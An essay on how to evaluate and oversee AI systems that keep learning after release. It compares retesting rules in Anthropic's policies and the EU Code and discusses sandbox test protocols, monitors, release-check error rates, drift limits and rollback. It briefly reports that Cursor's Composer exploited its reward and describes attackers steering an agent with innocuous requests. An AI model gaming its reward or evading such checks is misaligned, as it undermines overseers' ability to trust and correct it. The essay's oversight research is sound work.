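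Nobody knows how large $r$ is for a general assistant on dangerous tasks. But test-time training, MetaClaw's updates, human-written skills and a different harness for GPT-6 Astra have each raised a model's score by more than 15 points without a new base model. These experiments used tasks on which adaptation was likely to work, and most measured a single change rather than a monthly rate. The results are a good reason to have a margin, but they aren't enough to determine how wide it should be.

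The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model and a threshold. If a developer retests after fourfold growth, that buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover everything else, including bad elicitation and any gains from new tools. But the evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic admits that it couldn't confidently predict with its techniques whether a model was that far from a threshold. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

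In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. In version 2.2, Anthropic asked evaluators to forecast how far additional training and elicitation would raise results before the next round of testing. A model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic also meant the margin to cover people who fine-tuned the model through its own products or stole it.

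Dropping a number that no test could support was reasonable. But we can't use smooth improvement with scale to predict how a system that learns from its users will change, because its scale stays the same. The EU Code also requires a margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that stop working.

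A margin also shrinks as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. A similar rule would suit fast-changing systems, because the developer would have to show that the system will stay below the threshold until the next test.

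### One assistant under four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer retrains its coding assistant on user feedback every five hours and gives it a full safety evaluation in January and July. In February the assistant starts to get much better at finding exploitable flaws in software, because many security researchers use it for legitimate work. Its general coding scores barely change. The table shows how each approach would apply if it covered this developer.

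| Approach | What could prompt a test before July | Who would have to notice | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or the responsible officer's decision | Staff who run automated tests on existing models | A gain in one skill that barely affects the overall measure |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Nothing directly, though deploying a significantly more capable model requires a new analysis | Staff who decide what counts as significant | A gradual gain with no new release |
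| EU Code | A lighter test at a trigger point, or grounds to think that the safety case no longer holds | The developer, perhaps alerted by users or outside evaluators | A gain that the light tests don't measure |
| Predetermined change plan | A result outside the agreed limits, or a change the plan doesn't allow | Whoever runs the tests before each update | A gain on a task for which the plan sets no limit |

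Whether a changed model must be tested again also depends on the kind of risk. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyber operations but promised to keep assessing them. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed all references to them. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: large-scale cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of the two approaches in force for general-purpose models, the Code is therefore much more likely to catch this assistant, provided one of its light tests involves finding flaws.

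The Code also gives outsiders a better chance of noticing a change in a model's abilities. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. An outside team could test the assistant in April without waiting for the developer to suspect a change. The team would have to record exactly which checkpoint it tested, because the assistant would have changed by the next morning.

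A predetermined plan with the right test could trigger a response within hours. Of the four, only this one would automatically stop an update that missed the limit. Without a test of the assistant's ability to find flaws, all 864 updates could pass while that ability kept improving.

None of these approaches handles private memory well. If a model's gain came from notes in one customer's store, the developer's tests would miss it because they start with an empty store. They would also miss a gain from an adapter on someone's own computer. Only the tests before release can help in these cases.

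### Fixed dates or triggers

A fixed date is useful mainly because it requires testing even when the developer hasn't admitted, or even noticed, that anything has changed. Outsiders can also easily see whether a report came out on time. Because its policy set a deadline, Anthropic could tell that its evaluations were three days late, and it disclosed this. It would be much harder to establish that a company was three weeks late in recognising a "material" change. Staff can also plan around a fixed date, which helps when a proper evaluation takes a month.

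The disadvantage of testing at fixed intervals is that a dangerous gain can go untested until the next test. If the gain is equally likely to appear on any day of a 180-day interval, the average delay is 90 days. A developer could also time its releases around the test, with a cautious version shortly before and a more capable one shortly after, although under the EU Code a deliberate material change would require a new assessment anyway.

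A trigger can lead to retesting well before the next full evaluation. If an automated test has a 10% chance each day of detecting a dangerous gain in ability, it will take ten days on average to detect it, and the chance of missing it for a whole month is about 4%. These figures assume that each day's result is independent of the others, which probably isn't true. If the test contains no task that shows the gain, for example, it will miss the gain every day until the next full evaluation.

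Developers also have an incentive not to declare that a change requires a new test. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made this argument about its own earlier policy, under which crossing a threshold would have required costly safeguards or even a pause. Words such as "significantly" and "materially" give developers room to act on that incentive. A numerical limit gives them less room, but the company may still be the one that chooses the test.

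Version 2.2 and the EU Code both combined a date with triggers, which is better than either alone. The date limits how long a change can go unnoticed, and the triggers cover changes that someone can detect. For a system that updates every five hours, it would make sense to also test each update automatically against the last fully evaluated version, with limits agreed in advance. This would take little extra work for anyone who already runs release checks, but the system could still improve for up to six months at something nobody thought to test.

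## Testing how a system learns instead of one fixed version

Before release, a developer could also let copies of a system learn and test them along the way to find out how the system is likely to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this because testing after every adaptation, though ideal, is infeasible for a system that adapts often and differently for each user. Their position paper includes no experiments, so how well the approach works is still unknown.

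### Copies that learn in a sandbox

Evaluators would run many copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, over long series of sessions, giving each copy a different history. They could write a copy's tasks in advance, have simulated users react to its answers, or let it choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch its learning off, measure what it can do and what it tends to do, and then let it resume learning.

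Together, the results form a map of the abilities the system can reach and how often it reaches them. They also provide training data for a monitor, a separate program that forecasts a system's later test results from its current state and upcoming tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to be more helpful for ordinary use, and the monitor for catching an attacker who steers a copy of the system with a long series of harmless-looking requests. They cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

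*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests varying factors such as repetition, pauses between sessions, changes of topic and memory settings between histories. It also warns that simulated trust or distress isn't evidence about real people. This warning matters less for a coding agent, because its program can be checked by running tests.

### A protocol for a coding agent

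For example, an agent might save notes after every task and retrain a small adapter once a week on about 20 tasks. The protocol below would cover roughly six months of its use. The numbers are only suggestions.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task streams | 20 copies, four for each of five kinds of work: one repository, several unrelated repositories, a repository that its owners reorganise halfway, legitimate security research, and tasks picked by testers who play an attacker |
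| Update budget | 500 tasks per copy, with notes after each task and 25 adapter updates, all using the production code and settings |
| Test points | Before the first task, then after 20, 60, 120, 240 and 500 tasks |
| Held-out tasks | Four sets that never appear in a stream: the copy's own repositories, unfamiliar repositories, general release-day tasks (to detect forgetting), and dangerous tasks |
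| Curve to report | Score against the number of tasks learned from, for each held-out set, with a line for every copy |

At each test point, the evaluators test a duplicate of the copy and then delete the duplicate, because the agent could otherwise learn from its own tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay raises this danger for any system tested while it is still learning.

Short tests are enough in the middle of a run. *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on four blocks of tasks in sequence and tests it on all four after each stage, which shows what the model has gained and lost. The intermediate tests use 32 examples per block, and the final test uses more than 100. The coding protocol would need about 30,000 task attempts, a third of them for the learning itself, if it used 30 tasks per set at the intermediate points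 and 100 at the first and last.

At an assumed $1 per attempt, that comes to $30,000, though real agents could cost much more or less. In Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, where most sequences contain only tens of problems, the average cost per run ranged from $7.60 to $62.80, depending on the system.

The four copies in each group should get the same tasks in different orders, because results from a single order can be very misleading. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners for self-driving cars (programs that choose the car's path) on seven groups of driving situations, one group at a time. In simulated driving, one planner scored 0.823 before the updates and 0.318 after them. A repeat with a different random seed gave 0.364, but the same groups in reverse order gave 0.776. Most of the drop in the first run came from the last group, since the score averaged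 about 0.79 over the six earlier stages.

An average over all 20 copies would hide the highest line, which matters most for dangerous tasks, and the lowest, which matters most for ordinary work. If a line is still rising after 500 tasks, the run hasn't reached the adaptation ceiling, so its last point isn't an upper limit.

The protocol would also produce a little training data for the monitor. Six test points give 15 pairs of an earlier and a later score for each copy, or 300 pairs in total, but these come from only 20 histories. The evaluators should therefore check the monitor's forecasts on whole histories that it never trained on. They should also check whether events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

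### Why success on the next task can mislead

It would take far fewer resources to skip the held-out tasks and record how well the agent does on each new task as it arrives, a measure researchers call online accuracy. But Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) that online accuracy can be very misleading.

The researchers used a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks in the order in which people had uploaded them. A program that ignored the photographs and repeated the last label was right 50% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing, because consecutive photographs often showed the same landmark. The researchers then built an image classifier that trained only its last layer, and only on the most recent images. It reached 82% online accuracy, better than the established methods they compared it with, but at the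 end of the stream it recognised only 5% of test images covering the whole period.

Hammoud and colleagues instead tested on images slightly later in the stream, just far enough ahead that repeating a recent label no longer works. For the landmarks, this meant skipping 256 images. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 70 percentage points, while versions that trained on a random sample of all earlier images did about as well as before. On this test, methods that retained old information also tended to adapt better.

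A coding agent could benefit from the same kind of repetition. If five requests in a row are about the same bug, an agent that reapplies its last patch will seem to have learned a lot. Evaluators can detect this by scoring an agent that always repeats its last patch, and can prevent it by choosing tasks on which that agent fails.

Li and colleagues found that the choice of measure could also reverse a result. After the updates, one planner's predicted path was closer to a human driver's in 6 of 12 runs, but the planner drove worse in simulation in all 12. Evaluators would make the equivalent mistake with a coding agent if they scored how closely its edits match a programmer's without running the finished program.

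### The case for testing a fixed update process

How a deployed system behaves after six months depends on the snapshot it started from, the process that updates it, and its experience. On release day the developer already has the snapshot and the update process. If $z_n$ is the system's state after $n$ updates, $U$ the update process and $e_n$ the experience that goes into the next update, then

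$$z_{n+1} = U(z_n, e_n)$$

As long as $U$ stays the same, a developer can run it on realistic experience to sample the states that users will encounter later. This needn't take six months, because simulated tasks can run in parallel and without breaks.

Testing one fixed version of a model, however thoroughly, provides weaker evidence than testing how the model learns. In 2026, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proved that tests of a model's outputs alone cannot guarantee how the model will behave after an update. A developer who wants evidence about updated models therefore has to run the updates and test the results, and even those tests cannot guarantee how the model will behave after the next update.

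The number of copies tested limits what a developer can rule out. If none of 20 copies crosses a danger threshold, up to 14% of histories like theirs could still lead to a crossing, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, that figure falls to 1%, which would still be 10,000 memories in a product with a million separate ones. Streams in which testers play an attacker help because the testers look for a bad outcome instead of waiting for one to turn up.

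Developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this has a similar aim to testing how a system learns, but argue that it ignores the particular experience a deployed system will have. One round of fine-tuning also doesn't show the combined effect of 25 rounds, or whether a later round would undo an earlier one.

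### Where the argument can fail

The argument depends on the simulated experience being realistic, but nobody can simulate a programming library that doesn't exist yet. As with Baxter's theorem, good results on one distribution of tasks guarantee nothing about kinds of task that never occurred in it. If a new type of software flaw becomes public in March, an agent that helps people fix it could learn something that was not in any January sandbox test.

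New tools cause a similar problem because they can raise the agent's score immediately, as the change of harness did for GPT-6 Astra, and also change what the agent learns afterward. Testing every combination of tools isn't practical, because ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations. A developer could test the most common ones and repeat part of the protocol whenever it adds a powerful tool.

If the developer changes the update process, the earlier runs no longer reflect how the system learns. Cursor, for example, changed Composer's reward twice after the model had exploited it. Any report of a sandbox result should therefore state the exact reward, data filter, learning rate and memory rules used, and a change to any of them should be a reason to test again.

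Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two further problems on theoretical grounds. They consider both plausible for systems that keep learning, but they have measured neither.

In some systems, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail even when the laws governing them are known. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.001 points on some test and the gap doubles every ten updates. The gap reaches one point after about 100 updates and more than 30 points after 150. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 updates. If real agents behave like this, a monitor trained in the sandbox won't work for long after release.

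The other problem is that a system could have several stable outcomes, which mathematicians call attractors. For example, an agent whose early notes say that a project's tests are unreliable might keep ignoring failed tests and writing notes that confirm its view, while another copy with a luckier first week learns to trust them. If 5% of histories lead to a second outcome, a test of 20 copies has a 36% chance of missing it. A single pair of diverging copies can demonstrate sensitivity, but no number of copies that behave alike can prove that either problem never occurs.

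Li and colleagues' results show that the order of training data can matter a great deal, but they aren't evidence for either problem. Reversing the order of seven large blocks is a big change, and one damaging block at the end explains most of the difference.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that avoid both problems. A developer could choose update rules that make copies more alike when they have the same experience, or stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. It is an open question whether a useful general assistant can work under such limits. The researchers recommend starting with experiments on today's systems.

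### Months of memories

A deployed system's memories are especially hard to reproduce. The researcher Alex Mallen, cited in the essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, thinks evaluators might be able to generate a memory store as large as a real one, but that it would be much harder to recreate the chains of cause and effect inside it.

For example, an agent might note in March that a company's tests often fail on Fridays. In April it finds that a backup job causes the failures, and in May it changes how the company releases software. Each note depends on what the agent did after the previous one. A program that writes 500 plausible notes in an afternoon would probably produce few chains of notes like this. The protocol's 500 tasks would produce them only if the simulated company reacted realistically to the agent's actions.

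Evaluators could instead test copies of real deployed systems at intervals, but this would be expensive and require access to users' private work. Volunteers could share their memory stores, though they probably wouldn't be typical users. Companies could also test without realistic memories and hope the results apply to deployed systems. The essay cautiously suggests that this would be enough for systems that store text and can't drift far from the tested version. That seems too optimistic for abilities, because written skills alone can raise an agent's scores considerably, as they did in *SkillsBench*.

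### How errors build up over repeated release checks

A sandbox test before release doesn't remove the need to check each update, and even good checks become unreliable in large numbers. Suppose 5% of updates are harmful and a check misses a fifth of those. Each check then has a 1% chance of passing a harmful update. For 100 independent checks, the chance of passing at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

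A system updated every five hours would need 864 checks over 180 days to test every update. If each check independently had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 99.98%. To keep that total chance at 5%, each check could have an error rate of at most about 0.006%.

The checks probably aren't independent, since they use the same tests and share blind spots. This makes the 63% figure uncertain, but the expected number of harmful updates over 100 checks is still one. If the errors always occurred together, there would be a 1% chance of 100 harmful updates and a 99% chance of none.

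In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) limit the total error across checks by giving each later check a smaller share of a fixed allowance. With a total of 5%, the first check may use 3.0%, the second 0.8%, and so on, so the sum never exceeds 5% however many updates there are. They also calculate how many paired trials, in which the old and new versions attempt the same task, a developer needs to show that an old skill hasn't fallen by more than five points. The number depends heavily on the statistical method. With three skills to compare, a general-purpose method needs 4,229 pairs per skill for the first update, even if no result changes. A method that takes advantage of how rarely results change needs only 117. By the same formula, it would need 381 pairs per skill at the 864th update, which seems practical for automated coding tests.

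But strict checks also reject good updates. Ma and Wu tested their check on a simulated agent that learned to push objects, with up to 2,000 trials per update. The check let no harmful update through, but it missed 60.4% of the chances to adopt a good one. The agent finished with a success rate of 59.6%, compared with 100% for an agent that had no check and simply kept practising its old tasks. The simulation was very simple and practice worked perfectly in it, so the loss may be a different size in real systems. The result still shows that developers should count missed improvements as well as harmful updates.

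Whether an update passes also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Ma and Wu describe a skill that rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A check that allows a five-point loss from the original version would pass the final version. They therefore raise the reference score whenever a test confirms that a new version is at least as good. But to catch slow gains in dangerous abilities, the reference has to stay at the last fully evaluated version, so a careful developer would keep both references.

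Averages can hide losses here too. One of Li and colleagues' planners passed 32 of 56 driving scenarios before its updates and 28 afterwards. Those 28 included five it had previously failed, so it had lost nine of the original 32. For a coding agent, the release check should list the tasks that the previous version solved and the new one fails.

### A budget for harmful updates

A developer can also lower the total risk by releasing fewer updates. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) choose release dates in advance so that a system performs as well as possible on average while the expected number of harmful updates stays within a set limit. They use earlier training runs to estimate how likely each possible new version is to be worse than the one it would replace. Adding these probabilities for the planned releases gives the expected number of harmful updates,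 whether or not the errors are independent.

Waiting helps because steady improvement accumulates faster than random variation. In their model, a new version that comes $h$ training periods after the old one is worse with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average improvement per period, $\sigma$ the random variation, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to a coding agent with a new candidate every five hours and an average improvement of a tenth of the random variation.

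| Release schedule | Releases in 180 days | Chance that a release is worse | Expected number of worse releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 864 | 46% | 398 |
| Every 100th (about three weeks) | 8 | 16% | 1.3 |
| Every 400th (about twelve weeks) | 2 | 2.3% | 0.05 |

It makes sense to release often while the model is improving quickly and to wait when progress is noisy, so the optimal schedule is irregular. In the most favourable simulation, with a budget of 0.01 harmful updates, Zhou and colleagues' schedule achieved 82% of the gain from releasing every version, compared with 53% for the best regular schedule.

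The method suits a plan that a regulator approves in advance, and Zhou and colleagues cite the FDA's change control plans as a motivation. But it assumes that users' tasks stay the same, that new versions improve on average, and that releasing a version doesn't affect the data for training the next one. Cursor's live training violates the last assumption, since each checkpoint generates the feedback used to train the next one. The developer also has to estimate the risks, so a schedule that is estimated to stay within the budget may exceed it.

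A bigger limitation for safety is that "harmful" here means only that the new version performs worse on average. Most of the 398 worse releases in the table would be worse by a tiny amount, yet each counts as much as a disastrous one. An update that makes the agent much better at breaking into computers would probably count as an improvement.

### Drift limits, logs and rollback

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from its evaluated version and automatically re-evaluating it if it drifts further. The essay acknowledges that this and its other proposals are not fully developed. The main difficulty is deciding how to measure drift. Comparing weights is a poor measure, because a change to one layer can have a large effect and a growing memory store doesn't change the weights at all. Comparing test scores is more meaningful,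 but covers only what the tests measure.

The limit must also apply to the total distance from the evaluated version, not to each step. A tight limit prevents some useful learning, because the test can't always distinguish a welcome change from a dangerous one.

The essay also proposes checking a model's internal mechanisms after each batch of updates, for example to see whether the features that produce refusals are still there. This might detect a change before it affects the outputs. But current methods for finding such features assume that the model stays the same, so nobody can yet rely on them for a model that keeps learning.

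Update logs make it possible to find out when a harmful change happened and what caused it, though they don't prevent it. A useful log would record each version, the data and reward used to train it, and the results of its checks. Full copies of 864 checkpoints of a one-terabyte model, about the size of Composer 2, would take up 864 terabytes. Storing only the differences, at a twentieth of the size, would reduce this to about 43 terabytes, but restoring a late version would then mean applying hundreds of differences in order. Privacy may be the harder problem, because the data used for an update include users' code. Ma and Wu's log stores hashes, short fingerprints that can prove which data and version a developer used without revealing them. An investigator would still need the data to find out what the model learned.

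Rollback means restoring an earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer forecast the system reliably. Rollback works best if the developer notices the problem quickly. If update 100 is harmful and the developer discovers this at update 200, going back to update 99 also discards the good updates since then. Some effects remain even after a rollback, such as notes that the bad version saved in users' memory stores and code it has already written. Ma and Wu add that the restored version may no longer suit the work, because the tasks may have changed.

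### Tests triggered by change

A developer can't run a month-long evaluation after every update, but it can keep its evidence current by repeating only the tests whose results may no longer hold. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of conditions that would invalidate it. Under such a scheme, if the agent gets a new tool, the developer repeats the tests that depend on tools. If security work doubles as a share of the agent's training data, the developer tests its ability to find security flaws, even if its general coding score hasn't changed.

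Triggers also produce false alarms. With 20 automated tests per update and a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, 864 updates would produce about 173 false alarms, or nearly one a day. Staff would soon start to ignore them. A developer could require a second test to confirm each alarm before anyone investigates. This would reduce the number of false alarms to about two if the errors were independent, but it would also miss some real changes.

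Some changes will show up only with real users. *Position* recommends Lyft's method of alternating between an old and a new version in production and comparing the results. This avoids unrealistic simulations, but exposes customers to the new version before anyone knows whether it is worse. It also works less well for agents with memory, because the old version would inherit whatever the new one had saved during its turn, so the developer would need to give each version its own memory store. Dangerous abilities would still need separate tests, since few ordinary customers would ask the agent to use them.
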